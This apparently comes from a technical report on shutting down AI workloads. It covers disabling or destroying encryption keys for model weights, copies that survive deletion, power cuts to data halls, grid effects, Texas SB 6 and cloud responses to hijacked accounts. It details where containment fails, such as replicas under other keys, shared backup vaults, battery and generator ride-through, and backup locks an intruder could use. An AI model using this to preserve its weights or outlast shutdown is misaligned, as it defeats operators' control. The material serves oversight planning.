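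The 100 groups already running continue until someone stops them or their hardware fails. At the failure rate of Meta's training cluster, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a group of four servers has a 0.92 percent chance of being interrupted on any day, and an interrupted group cannot reload its weights. About 76 of the 100 groups would still be running after 30 days, and half after about 75. These estimates assume that inference servers fail as often as training servers and that no server has a copy of the weights on its local disk, which would let it recover from some failures.

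So the administrator still has to terminate the 400 machines, which AWS's default limits allow in one burst. Disabling the key should come first. Then, if a scheduler or instance group launches replacements, they can't load the weights once P + C has passed.

### Who holds the switch

The answers above assume a master key that the developer can disable. Whether it can depends on which kind of key protects the weights.

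By default, the provider manages the encryption keys and the developer cannot disable them, as AWS's *Enable and disable keys* states for the keys that AWS manages for its customers. The provider could presumably disable such a key, but some protect many customers' data, and disabling one of those would lock out all of those customers. To lock one customer's files, a provider would do better to block access to the files or suspend the account.

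The developer's administrators decide when to disable or delete a customer-managed key. The provider runs the key service, so it can still interfere with the key's use. Suspending an AWS account also blocks the customer's requests to use or enable a key, and closing the account makes its keys inaccessible.

A developer can also replace the key that a lock would rely on. Google lets customers switch a disk from one key to another without interrupting work, because only the small data key needs re-encrypting. Azure Storage lets customers switch between their own keys and Microsoft's at any time. Anyone planning to use a key as an emergency lock should therefore check which key protects the weights and limit who can change it.

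Some customers keep the master key outside the cloud. In AWS's *External key stores*, the customer runs its own key manager, and AWS reaches it only through proxy software that the customer also runs. AWS can't view, manage or delete the key. If the customer turns off the proxy, new requests to encrypt or decrypt fail. AWS has described this as "effectively a kill switch", though keys already cached in AWS's services continue to work for a while.

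AWS encrypts the data with its own key material before sending it to the customer's key manager for a second round of encryption. Neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt the result alone, so either can lock the weights. If the proxy fails or responds too slowly, the customer cannot start machines or read files that depend on the key, just as if someone had disabled it. AWS therefore advises most customers against this arrangement.

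With confidential computing, the processor produces a signed statement of what software it is running, in a process called attestation. The key service releases the key only if the statement matches a list that the key's owner has approved, so a thief who copied the encrypted weights to an ordinary server would get no key. Whoever controls the list can remove an entry to stop future key releases to that software. As before, a server that already has the key can keep using it, and the weights it has loaded stay in memory. The provider may be unable to read the weights on a confidential computing machine, but it can still turn the machine off.

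### When destroying the key counts as destroying the weights

Crypto-shredding makes data permanently unreadable by destroying its encryption key. For a checkpoint spread across thousands of drives, this is far easier than overwriting every copy, and it also works on any backup or replica that depends on the same key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the technique cryptographic erase and describes it in SP 800-88, its guidance on sanitizing storage media, last revised in 2025. Crypto-shredding works only if the owner destroys every copy of the key and nobody ever stored the data unencrypted.

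Meeting the first condition takes longer than the waiting periods suggest. Google needs 45 days after destroying a key to remove it from all its active and backup systems. Including the waiting period, that is 75 days from the request by default, or 46 with the one-day minimum. If a key version protects files under a retention lock, which prevents anyone from deleting them before a set date, a Google customer also cannot destroy that key version until that date.

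AWS customers can keep master keys in dedicated hardware modules through a service called CloudHSM. AWS does not remove a deleted key from the modules' backups, so a module restored from an old backup could contain the key again. The customer also has to find and delete the backups made while the key existed.

Customers who bring their own keys to AWS have a faster method, because they can delete the imported key material from AWS without a waiting period. According to AWS's *Delete imported key material*, the key then becomes unusable right away, apart from the usual propagation delay. Importing the same material again restores the key, but if the customer also destroys its own copy, nobody can restore it. A developer could therefore in principle make a checkpoint permanently unreadable within minutes, though it would give up the week it would otherwise have to reverse the decision.

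A decrypted data key that a program has saved to a log or a file can also still decrypt the weights after the master key is destroyed. Such a leak is unlikely when S3 or a disk service handles the encryption, because the customer's programs never see the data keys. The risk is greater when developers encrypt files themselves before uploading them.

The ban on unencrypted storage is harder to check because it depends on how the weights were stored in the past. Google encrypts every disk it stores, but a customer can apply its own key only when creating the disk. To protect an existing disk, the customer has to copy it, and the original stays under Google's key until somebody deletes it. Destroying the customer's key would make the copy unreadable but leave the original readable. AWS KMS also keeps no record of the files that customers have encrypted with a key, so an administrator has to reconstruct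 the list from usage logs.

If a developer encrypts all its models with one key, destroying that key to get rid of a dangerous model would also destroy the others. Using a separate key for each model avoids this. Google Cloud recommends narrowly scoped keys partly so that a customer can shred one resource without affecting others.

Shredding also has to wait until every program that holds the weights has ended. An inference server has a complete or partial copy in its GPU memory, and a program with access to that memory can write the weights to a new file, encrypted with a different key or not at all. An administrator who destroys the key while these servers are still running can't be sure that the weights are gone.

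## Copies that survive a suspension or a deletion

Disabling or destroying a key blocks access only to the copies encrypted with it. A developer that has used weeks of GPU time on a model usually keeps several copies, and the provider's storage service may keep deleted ones in case the deletion was a mistake.

### Where the copies are

Suppose a developer stores a model's weights in AWS's Northern Virginia region under a master key called key A. A few months later, the same weights could exist in all of these places:

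| Copy | Key that protects it | If someone disables key A |
|---|---|---|
| The file that the inference servers load | Key A | Locked |
| An older version of that file | Key A | Locked |
| A snapshot (saved copy) of a disk that held the weights | Key A | Locked |
| A deleted snapshot in AWS's Recycle Bin | Key A | Locked |
| A replica in the Frankfurt region | Key B, in Frankfurt | Readable |
| A replica in another AWS account | That account's key | Readable |
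| A backup in an "air-gapped" vault | AWS's own key by default | Readable once restored |
| The local drives of the inference servers | A key inside each server | Readable until the machine terminates |
| A container image with the weights packed inside | The image store's key | Readable |
| A download at another provider | The other provider's key | Readable |

The Frankfurt replica stays readable after an administrator disables key A, because an ordinary AWS key works only in the region where the customer created it. When S3 copies the file, it decrypts the weights with key A, sends them to Frankfurt, and encrypts them again there with key B. Disabling key A stops every new inference server in Virginia from loading the model, but anyone with access to the replica can start the same service in Frankfurt a few minutes later.

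If the developer had kept every copy in one region under key A, a single request would have locked them all without anyone needing to know where they were. Two keys require two requests, which an administrator who knows about key B can easily make. The extra copies a provider makes for reliability don't require more requests, since they are copies of the same encrypted file.

But if backups share a key with the originals, a thief or a careless administrator could lock both. AWS sells a product to prevent that. Its *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a backup store that the customer can share with other accounts, including accounts at other companies, which can then restore the backups. AWS encrypts these vaults with its own key unless the customer chooses a different one. This gives a company a good way to recover if an intruder controls its main account, but it also means that a partner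 can restore a developer's weights even after the developer has disabled all its own keys.

### How long deleted data stays recoverable

The length of the soft-delete period depends on the provider and on what the customer deletes.

| What the customer deletes or loses | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored file | No period by default; old versions stay indefinitely if versioning is on | 7 days by default, 90 at most | 7 days by default, 365 at most |
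| A disk or backup | No period by default; at most 7 days for disks and 365 for snapshots | Varies by service | 14 days by default for backups, 180 at most |
| The whole account, project or subscription | 90 days | About 30 days, less for stored files | Usually 90 days |
| Erasure from the provider's own backups | No separate figure in its account-closure guide | Within 180 days of the request | Within 180 days of the subscription's end |

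On Google Cloud, nobody can read a soft-deleted file until it is restored, and ordinary listings leave it out, so an administrator who checks the storage after a deletion may see nothing. Files that an automatic cleanup rule deletes also go into soft delete. Under the default seven-day retention period, a training job that saved a checkpoint every 33 minutes, as Meta's did, and automatically deleted old ones would have about 300 hidden checkpoints at any time.

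An administrator can't shorten the period for a file that is already in soft delete, because Google Cloud applies a new setting only to later deletions. To avoid the soft-delete period, an administrator can switch soft delete off, wait 30 seconds for the change to spread, and then delete the file. Someone who deletes the file first has to wait a week or destroy the key. If the customer also keeps old versions, the first deletion only turns the file into an old version, and the soft-delete period begins when somebody deletes that version.

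Azure has the same rule about later deletions, according to Microsoft. Microsoft turns on soft delete for storage accounts created on its website but not for those created with PowerShell, a command-line tool. A company that builds everything with scripts may therefore have no recovery period without realizing it.

These protections don't cover deletions at a higher level. Azure customers can't recover files from a deleted storage account, and Google customers can't use soft delete after deleting the project. Both companies let customers block such deletions, and a developer with valuable weights should do so.

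AWS's Recycle Bin protects disks, snapshots and machine images only after the customer writes rules for it (AWS, *How does Recycle Bin work?*). Customers can also lock a rule so that nobody can change it until 7 to 30 days after it is unlocked (AWS, 2022). If a locked rule with a seven-day delay keeps deleted snapshots for 365 days, and one of them contains a dangerous model, an administrator could unlock the rule, wait a week, remove it, restore the snapshot and delete it again. This should get rid of the snapshot on day 7 instead of day 365.

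### What happens to a suspended customer's data

If a suspension lasts more than nine months, Google Cloud marks the project for deletion and fully deletes it about 30 days later. It deletes some resources, including files in Cloud Storage, well before those 30 days are over. A suspended developer therefore has about nine months to win an appeal before it risks losing its stored checkpoints.

According to Google Cloud, when a project is deleted, Google first sends a suspension signal to every product the project uses, which starts a recovery period of up to 30 days. Google then sends a second signal to begin deleting, waits for each product to acknowledge it, and repeats the signal if necessary. Erasing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request, and the last backups expire within six months. If the six months run from the day Google marks the project for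 deletion, the last of a suspended customer's data disappears about 15 months after the suspension.

Google also crypto-shreds files in Cloud Storage, so they can become unreadable well before it overwrites the drives. Customers can't load a model from Google's internal backups, so those backups matter more to someone who needs proof that the weights are gone.

Microsoft says it keeps a customer's data for 90 days after a paid subscription ends and then has up to 90 more days to delete it, including backup copies. Some subscriptions get less time. The Chinese edition of Microsoft's documentation gives a range of 1 to 90 days for a disabled subscription before permanent deletion.

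### Write-once locks and legal holds

Some customers need to store data so that nobody can delete it early. US financial regulators, for example, require brokers to preserve certain records. Providers offer write-once storage for this. Users can create and read a file but can't change or delete it until a set date.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two lock modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked file. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete the file or shorten its retention period. The only way to delete it sooner is to close the AWS account. Azure's equivalent is a locked retention policy, which can last from one day to 400 years.

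A legal hold lasts until someone removes it. On AWS, any user with the right permission can remove it, so it offers little protection against the customer's own administrators. AWS also has an "event hold", which keeps the file locked while the hold is on and for a set time after its release. An investigator who didn't know how long a case would last could use one to keep a checkpoint until a year after the case closed.

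With these locks in place, an administrator can think they have deleted a model when they haven't. If they send S3 an ordinary delete request for a locked file, S3 reports success and adds a "delete marker" that hides the file, but the locked version remains. S3 rejects the request only if it names the specific version.

AWS customers can also lock their backups. A customer that locks a backup vault in compliance mode has a grace period of at least three days in which to remove the lock. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can delete a backup before its retention period ends, and a backup with retention set to "Always" is kept forever. An intruder with enough access could use this to make a copy of the weights undeletable unless the developer noticed and removed the lock during the grace period. Closing the account gets around this lock too, because AWS deletes the vault's contents after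 90 days if nobody reopens the account, but that is a drastic step if the company runs everything else in the same account.

### Destroying weights and keeping evidence

After a serious incident, a developer may have to choose between destroying a dangerous model and preserving it. Destroying it prevents anyone from stealing or restarting it. But investigators may need the weights to reproduce what the model did, and a company that erases them when it expects a lawsuit could be accused of destroying evidence.

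A write-once lock alone is a poor compromise, because it keeps the weights from being deleted but not from being read. Anyone who had permission to load the model before the lock was applied can still load it. A better arrangement is to keep one copy under a lock, disable its encryption key, give control of the key to people outside the team that ran the model, and destroy the other copies. This preserves the weights as evidence, and nobody can run them unless someone enables the key. The remaining risk is that the wrong person enables it.

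Destroying the key would remove that risk, but it would also make the evidence unreadable. A Google customer can't destroy the key while a retention lock is in effect. AWS's guide to Object Lock describes a lock on the file, not on the key, so an AWS customer could presumably destroy the key and leave a preserved file that nobody can read. Anyone relying on an AWS lock to preserve evidence should therefore protect the key as well.

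Evidence can also disappear because nobody acts in time. According to Microsoft, a write-once policy or legal hold on Azure doesn't save files that are already in soft delete. Google's retention locks don't affect soft-deleted files either. With a seven-day soft-delete period, if a developer deletes a checkpoint on Monday and a court orders the developer on Thursday to preserve everything, somebody has to restore the checkpoint before the following Monday and then place the hold on the restored copy.

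### The UniSuper deletion

The best-documented case of a provider deleting a large customer's systems by mistake happened in 2024 to UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund with more than 647,000 members. The fund ran hundreds of virtual machines in a "private cloud" on Google Cloud VMware Engine, a service that lets companies run VMware's software on Google's hardware.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion of one of UniSuper's private clouds to a parameter that Google staff left blank when they set up the cloud with an internal tool in early 2023. The tool set a fixed term of one year by default, which nobody at Google knew it would do. When the year ended, Google's systems automatically deleted the private cloud. UniSuper received no warning because Google normally sends one only when the customer has requested the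 deletion.

The outage began on 29 April 2024, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). The public notices of UniSuper (2024) give the rest of the dates:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 May | UniSuper publishes its first notice of the outage |
| 9 May | Members can log in and see their balances |
| 10 May | Members can request lump-sum withdrawals online |
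| 13 May | The mobile app and most online services are back |
| 15 May | UniSuper reports that all services for members are restored |

Logins took ten days to come back and full service took 16. Investments and pension payments continued throughout.

The accounts differ on how much Google deleted. In their joint statement of 8 May, the chief executives of UniSuper and Google Cloud wrote that UniSuper had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion had removed both. Google's later report describes a single private cloud spread over two zones of one region, and adds that UniSuper's other private clouds, its account and its projects were untouched. UniSuper has since added a note to the statement referring readers to Google's report as a clarification. In both versions the duplicate didn't help, because both copies belonged to the same private cloud and Google's systems deleted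 them together.

UniSuper's backups with another provider survived, and the joint statement credits them with limiting the loss of data. Google's later report says that backups in its own Cloud Storage, in the same region, also survived and were instrumental in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. This weakens the Pragmatic Engineer's conclusion that UniSuper would have lost everything without the backups at the other provider. Neither company has explained how much of the data came from each place.

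Google also writes that its services have safeguards such as soft delete and advance notice, but it does not explain why soft delete could not restore this private cloud. It has since retired the internal tool and checked its other customers' private clouds for the same setting.

UniSuper's two-week outage is a poor guide to how long a deletion would keep an AI model offline, because UniSuper and Google had to rebuild networks, security settings, databases and hundreds of machines that depended on one another. A developer with one surviving copy of its weights has far less to rebuild, so it could serve users again within hours if it found the GPUs.

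## Cutting power to an AI data hall

Cutting a server's power erases the weights in its GPU memory, while locking or deleting the stored files does not. It works even when the control plane is down and the scheduler keeps trying to restart the job. But data centers contain a lot of equipment meant to keep servers running when the power fails, and most of it reacts the same way when someone cuts the power on purpose.

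The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center then operating, had 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the power for its computers alone. One megawatt serves about 250 homes at peak demand, according to *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026), a guide from ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid. At that rate, the computers at Colossus 2 would draw as much power as about 236,000 homes at peak demand.

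### From the transmission line to the rack

Electricity for a large data center arrives on a high-voltage transmission line. It passes through one or more main transformers, then medium-voltage substations, then low-voltage wiring to the halls, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). The main component of the low-voltage stretch is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which feeds the servers from stored energy when the grid supply fails. Generators take over in longer outages.

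The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes three kinds of UPS in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A centralized UPS serves 2 to 5 MW of equipment from batteries that last long enough for a generator to start. Rack-mounted units do the same job for 3 to 4 kW each. A diesel rotary UPS uses a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries to supply power until a diesel engine has started.

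At those sizes, a site like Colossus 2 would need roughly 190 to 470 centralized units, or 240,000 to 315,000 rack-mounted ones. Either number is too many to switch off by hand in an emergency.

Many halls have two separate power feeds, usually called A and B, so that servers keep running if one fails. To cut power to a row of racks, an operator has to open the breakers on both feeds.

| What somebody disconnects | What takes over | How long the servers keep running |
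|---|---|---|
| The grid connection | Batteries or flywheels, then generators | As long as the fuel lasts |
| The grid connection, with the generators blocked | Batteries | About 5 minutes at one Google site in London |
| One of a row's two feeds | The other feed | Indefinitely, unless the other feed overloads |
| Both feeds to racks that have their own batteries | The rack batteries | Tens of seconds |
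| Everything, including the rack batteries | Nothing | They stop at once |

### Why opening the grid connection is not enough

Google's London outage of October 2026 shows what it takes for a well-equipped site to lose power, and the incident report describes the site's design in unusual detail. An industrial controller monitors the grid supply. When the voltage drops, the controller starts the generators and switches the site to them while batteries supply the power.

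On 20 October, feed B was disconnected for repairs, and a cable fault outside the site cut off feed A at 6:53 a.m. local time. The controller should have started the generators, but its sensors were on the grid side of feed B's open breaker, where the cable was still live. It therefore detected a healthy supply and did not start them. When staff tried to switch the supply remotely, the controller blocked that for the same reason. The servers began to lose power at 7:00. Staff had to move the site to a standby grid connection, which restored power to the halls at 8:20.

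The hall lost power only because one feed was open, the other had failed, the generators had not started and the batteries had run out. Someone cutting power deliberately would have to create the same conditions, and would do best to block the generators before opening the main breakers.

If somebody had opened the site's breakers on purpose that morning, with the grid cables outside still live, the controller would presumably have missed that too, and the site would have lost power in about five minutes. Google has since reprogrammed the controller to check the position of the breakers as well as the voltage. This is clearly better for customers, but it also means that opening the breakers should now start the generators.

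Google's engineers received their first alert at 7:04, four minutes after the servers began to fail. Anyone cutting power to stop a workload would have no time to reverse the decision once the batteries had run out.

### Emergency power-off and the Strasbourg fire

An emergency power-off (EPO) control disconnects a whole room or zone at once. It has to cut both power feeds downstream of the central batteries, or the UPS will keep supplying power. Where racks have their own batteries, it would need to disconnect those too, or the racks would keep running until the batteries ran out.

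The usual reason to want a control that cuts power to a data hall is fire, because using water on live electrical equipment can kill firefighters. The fire at French cloud provider OVHcloud's Strasbourg data center shows what can happen without one.

A fire started on the ground floor of OVH's SBG2 building during the night of 9 to 10 March 2021. It spread quickly through the whole building and partly destroyed 4 of the 12 rooms next door, according to *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du stockage de données OVH* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French office that investigates industrial accidents. The local fire service found that the site had no general cut-off device. The electricity supplier's crew arrived at 1:20 a.m. and had trouble cutting the power. Firefighters had the fire under control at about 10 a.m., after the grid supply was off and a fireboat had arrived.

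That was more than eight hours after the crew reached the site, but the missing cut-off explains only part of the delay. BEA-RI (2024) lists the delay in making the site electrically safe among the reasons the fire spread, along with the building's design, the lack of automatic extinguishers and the limited water supply.

BEA-RI advised data center operators to work with the fire services on emergency plans that include cutting the power. OVH replied that cutting power to a data center directly affects thousands of its customers, but that it was putting emergency procedures in place to do so quickly.

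OVH's concern is reasonable. An EPO takes down every customer in the room, even if someone presses it by mistake. Taking everyone down is acceptable in a fire, when the equipment may burn anyway, but an EPO is a poor way to stop one customer's job in a shared hall. It makes much more sense where a single AI developer rents the whole hall.

### How a Dutch data center went down and came back

On 15 July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop hit the grid supply to a Dutch data center where Google rents space. According to Google Cloud (2026), the outage that followed lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes. Its report is one of the best public records of how a data hall fails and recovers.

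Both feeds tripped. The rotary UPS behind feed B worked, but the one behind feed A did not. Three rows of servers that had depended on feed A then began to switch to feed B. Two rows switched successfully. The third overloaded a breaker and lost both supplies because the load on the breaker differed from what it should have been. Google was still investigating why.

The cooling failure did far more damage. The electrical disturbance knocked out the device that controlled the chillers, the cold-water pumps did not restart, and the backup cooling was unavailable because of construction work.

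| Time (US Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:24 | The voltage drops, the backup for feed A fails and the cooling pumps stop |
| 16:30 | Google receives a power alert |
| 16:37 | Two rows of servers are on feed B and the third has no power |
| 17:32 | Six storage clusters overheat and shut down automatically |
| 18:29 | The hall reaches 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines |
| 19:00 | Google starts shutting down its VMware servers and their network devices |
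| 19:55 | Every one of those devices that Google can reach is off |
| 21:05 | Cooling recovers |
| 22:40 | A technician arrives to revive the servers that give remote access to equipment |
| 23:55 | The storage clusters are healthy again |
| 02:36 | The VMware customers' systems are healthy |
| 08:42 | The last bare-metal customers' servers are healthy |

Google took 55 minutes to shut down the VMware equipment, which served only 24 private clouds belonging to 20 customers. It worked cautiously to protect customers' data, so the time is a poor guide to how fast a shutdown could be. But the shutdown began half an hour after the hall had passed its safe temperature and two and a half hours after the first alert. Google has promised to improve the automatic triggers for such shutdowns.

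Google's staff could switch off only equipment they could reach over the network. By then the network switches were also overheating, and someone later had to go to the site before Google could finish the recovery. An operator who plans to cut power as a last resort after the network fails will therefore need people in the building. Google did not run this building and relied on the facility's owner to repair the power and cooling.

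The hall took about two hours to reach 44°C. GPU racks give off more heat than most servers, so a hall full of them would presumably reach that temperature sooner, and a liquid-cooled hall might overheat within minutes if its pumps stopped. Operators cutting power to such a hall should stop the servers before the cooling. An emergency power-off (EPO) that cuts both at once is safer than a fault that stops only the pumps, because the servers stop producing heat.

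Google also cut power in London during the heatwave of July 2022. Engineers spent the day trying to repair failed cooling systems, then powered down part of the zone at 6 p.m. to prevent further damage, according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*.

### Unsaved work and damaged storage

When power goes out without warning, a training job loses its work since the last checkpoint, as it would in any abrupt stop. The storage systems can take longer to recover than the job does.

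In the London outage, many storage devices lost power while in use and had to check and repair their data afterwards. Google's engineers held off restarting other services during the repairs because doing so would have made the recovery worse. Power returned to the halls at 8:20 a.m., but customers' virtual machines did not start coming back until 12:01 p.m. By 1:08 p.m., 99.5 percent of them were working.

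A provider could avoid most of this damage by stopping the instances through software first and cutting the power only to whatever was still running. This adds a few minutes when everything works. If the software has failed, or an intruder controls it, the provider may have to accept the damage.

Restoring power can also restart the workload if a scheduler still holds the job. In London, Google's cluster management software began rescheduling jobs 20 minutes after the halls had power again.

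### What a sudden cut does to the grid

A power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. If a large user suddenly disconnects, generators briefly produce too much power, the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz, and the voltage rises too. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but until recently had no reason to plan for the sudden loss of large customers.

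At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centers. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another fault. Voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, falling to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

That is low enough to stop unprotected computers, which tend to drop out at around 50 to 70 percent of normal voltage, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*. The data centers switched to their backup systems, and demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 MW. NERC found that utility equipment had not disconnected any of that load.

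Much of this demand would normally have returned within moments, because a battery UPS returns its load to the grid once the voltage recovers. But many data centers also count voltage dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW then left the grid and did not return for hours.

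The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment to bring the voltage back down. NERC did not consider the event dangerous, but warned that larger losses could be.

A larger one came on 22 July 2026, after another line failed in Northern Virginia. According to PJM, which runs the grid there, 2,970 MW of data center demand moved to backup power, which raised the voltage and led another 1,099 MW to follow. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two figures combined, perhaps because some demand had already returned. Its operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, well under the 30-minute limit.

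Cutting off all of Colossus 2's computers would remove about a quarter as much demand as the grid lost that day, and PJM's grid would probably have coped. A smaller grid, or one already short of spare capacity, might not. The second wave in 2026 is a particular worry because it means abruptly cutting one large site could push its neighbors onto their generators too. Telling the grid operator beforehand and shutting down in steps would reduce this risk. A 946 MW site shutting down over 30 minutes would shed only about 32 MW a minute.

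In both events, the data centers kept computing. *Voltage Ride-Through in Large Loads* (2026) notes that when a data center switches to its own power, the grid operator sees the same loss of load as if the site had shut down. A utility meter reading of zero is therefore very weak evidence that an AI job has stopped.

Regulators now want data centers to stay connected through short disturbances. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that Texas approved rules in July 2026 under which a site that trips off during a disturbance could be ordered to disconnect. PJM expects similar national requirements in 2027. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an AWS data center power engineer, argues that the industry should help write the settings for staying connected and retire the schemes that count disturbances and keep sites off the grid for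 hours.

### The Texas law on disconnecting data centers

Texas has gone furthest in letting officials order large data centers off the grid. An energy company executive told Utility Dive that during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, the state's utilities cut off millions of homes while nearby industrial sites kept running. Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), signed in June 2025, is partly meant to prevent a repeat. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* described the law's remote disconnection power as a "kill switch".

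The text of Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains three separate powers:

| Who it covers | What the site must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Customers that connect at transmission voltage after 2025, with exceptions for critical industry and gas facilities | Have equipment installed before connection that lets the utility curtail them | During "firm load shed", when utilities cut off customers to save the grid |
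| Sites above a threshold, normally 75 MW, whose backup generators can serve at least half their demand | Run the generators or cut their demand | In a grid emergency, after ERCOT has used nearly all its other tools |
| New large sites that share a grid connection with an existing power plant | Whatever conditions the state regulator sets | During the events the regulator specifies |

The first of these is the "kill switch." This part of the law sets no minimum load, although Utility Dive gives a 75 MW threshold. It leaves the switch mostly to local utilities, which must develop the procedure and, where feasible, consult the customer about how to shed load. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, utilities in the state also decide whom to cut off, because they know their own networks better than ERCOT does.

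The regulator has been strict with data centers that share a connection with a power plant. In the spring of 2026 it approved two, of 265 MW and 760 MW, on condition that they reduce demand or switch to backup generation within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT. In July it approved a 260 MW AI data center to be developed with Google beside a wind farm, and required it to disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes. ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Wilden (2026) writes in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the July order could become a template for other sites that draw power directly from a plant.

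Crusoe, the company that proposed the July project, argued that shutting down within 30 minutes would cause hardware failures and data loss. The regulator answered that the developers had accepted these risks in exchange for a faster grid connection. Crusoe's argument about data loss seems weak, because a training job can save a checkpoint in well under 30 minutes and the storage damage in London followed a power cut with no warning. It is harder to judge whether repeated quick shutdowns wear out GPU hardware.

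According to ERCOT's *New Market Facing Functionalities* (2026), ERCOT built software to send machine-readable instructions to the affected sites. The first version, planned for the end of June 2026, covers only those that share a connection with a power plant. The rules for using the software were still in draft that autumn. ERCOT's *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026) invited comments on the procedure and on how sites should register.

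### What a remote cut-off for AI would need

SB 6 protects the grid, so it matters little to Texas officials whether a data center's computers keep running on diesel. A law meant to stop a dangerous AI system would have to shut down the computers even if they have backup power.

The cut-off would have to control the grid breakers on every feed, the generators, the central batteries and any batteries in the racks. Its commands would need priority over the site's automatic controls, because in London such controls blocked an instruction from the site's staff. It would have to keep the cooling running until the servers were off. It would also need meters inside the hall that measured the power reaching each row, to confirm that the cut-off had worked.

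Local staff would need a way to do all this by hand if the remote link failed, and they would have to practice. After the London outage, Google made its facility staff rehearse the updated emergency procedure twice every shift.

Security may be the hardest requirement. A system that can turn off a 946 MW site remotely would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to damage a rival's AI program or disturb the grid, and a false command could make its victims lose most of a day. A safer design might require two people at different organizations to approve each command, or send an order that staff on site have to carry out. Either would slow the cut, probably by minutes, compared with the hours lost at Strasbourg because it had no switch.

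## Automated responses to cryptomining and compromised accounts

Cloud providers restrict hijacked accounts every day, far more often than they cut power to a data hall. Someone who steals a cloud credential often wants to mine cryptocurrency or run AI models at the account owner's expense. Providers' software looks for signs of this, restricts the account and notifies the owner, often before any employee has looked at the case.

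### What sets off an alarm

The clearest sign of a compromised account is a key that has appeared in public. GitHub scans every public change for credentials and reports the ones it finds to the companies that issued them. An exposed key is compromised whether or not anyone has used it, so the provider doesn't have to judge the customer's behavior.

Other signals come from what the account does. Mining machines usually connect to a pool, a group of miners that shares its earnings, and security teams keep lists of pool addresses. Microsoft's *Security alerts reference guide* includes an alert for when a machine launched by a suspicious user in an Azure subscription contacts a known pool. Other alerts cover unusually fast launches of virtual machines and odd patterns of use across regions. According to Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*, Google compares a project with what most legitimate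 customers use, with the project's own history and with the typical behavior of malicious projects. Google doesn't publish how it weighs these factors, so outsiders can't tell how unusual a project has to be before Google flags it.

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a mining campaign that began on 2 November 2025. The attackers used stolen credentials from an unfamiliar network, made requests that were unusual for those accounts, and launched machines that contacted mining addresses. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, combined these weak signals into one critical finding. AWS alerted the customers and recommended ways to clean up, but doesn't mention shutting down any of the miners itself.

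Scanning for leaked keys covers a shrinking share of break-ins. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), weak or missing credentials account for 47.1 percent of the intrusions Google observed in its cloud in the first half of 2025 and 27.2 percent in the second. The share due to flaws in third-party software that customers had installed rose from 2.9 to 44.5 percent. Those intrusions involve no leaked key, and the provider may not notice them until the machines start behaving oddly.

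### From a restricted key to a suspended billing account

| Response | What it blocks | Running machines | How the customer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS quarantine policy | A list of risky actions by one user | Keep running | Replace the key and follow the support case |
| Google Cloud warning | Nothing yet | Keep running | Fix the problem and respond on the appeals page |
| Google Cloud project suspension | The whole project | Shut down | Fix the problem and appeal |
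| Google Cloud billing account suspension | Every project the account pays for | Shut down | Pay, or prove identity with documents or a code |

The AWS policy is the narrowest of these. *AWS compromised key quarantine v2* (mangchhe, 2024) reproduces the notice warning customers of "excessive charges from unauthorized activity". According to AWS, the current version of the policy blocks the user from launching or starting machines, creating new keys, or calling the AI models that AWS hosts in its Bedrock service. It also blocks the user from reading files in S3 and scheduling encryption keys for deletion. A thief therefore can't use that user's permissions to download a developer's model weights or destroy the key that protects them.

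AWS intends the policy to leave existing resources alone. Machines the thief has launched keep running, and the owner can still terminate them because the policy doesn't deny termination. However, the policy can break a customer's own programs if they use the leaked key. For example, a training job that reads its data from S3 as that user would fail at its next read. The restricted user also can't disable or delete access keys, so another administrator has to do that.

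AWS could disable a leaked key outright, which would lock the thief out within seconds, according to the available measurements. Instead, it quarantines the key. Techzine reported that AWS told customers that quarantine limits the risk without immediately disrupting their systems, and that replacing the key is their job. *AWS Security makes an inscrutable choice*, a column reprinted by ThreatCluster, calls that position wrong, partly because a list of forbidden actions has to keep growing. AWS added about 29 actions in one update, according to Clark (2024) in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*. A practitioner quoted in TNW's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* argues that the policy still lets a thief do a lot.

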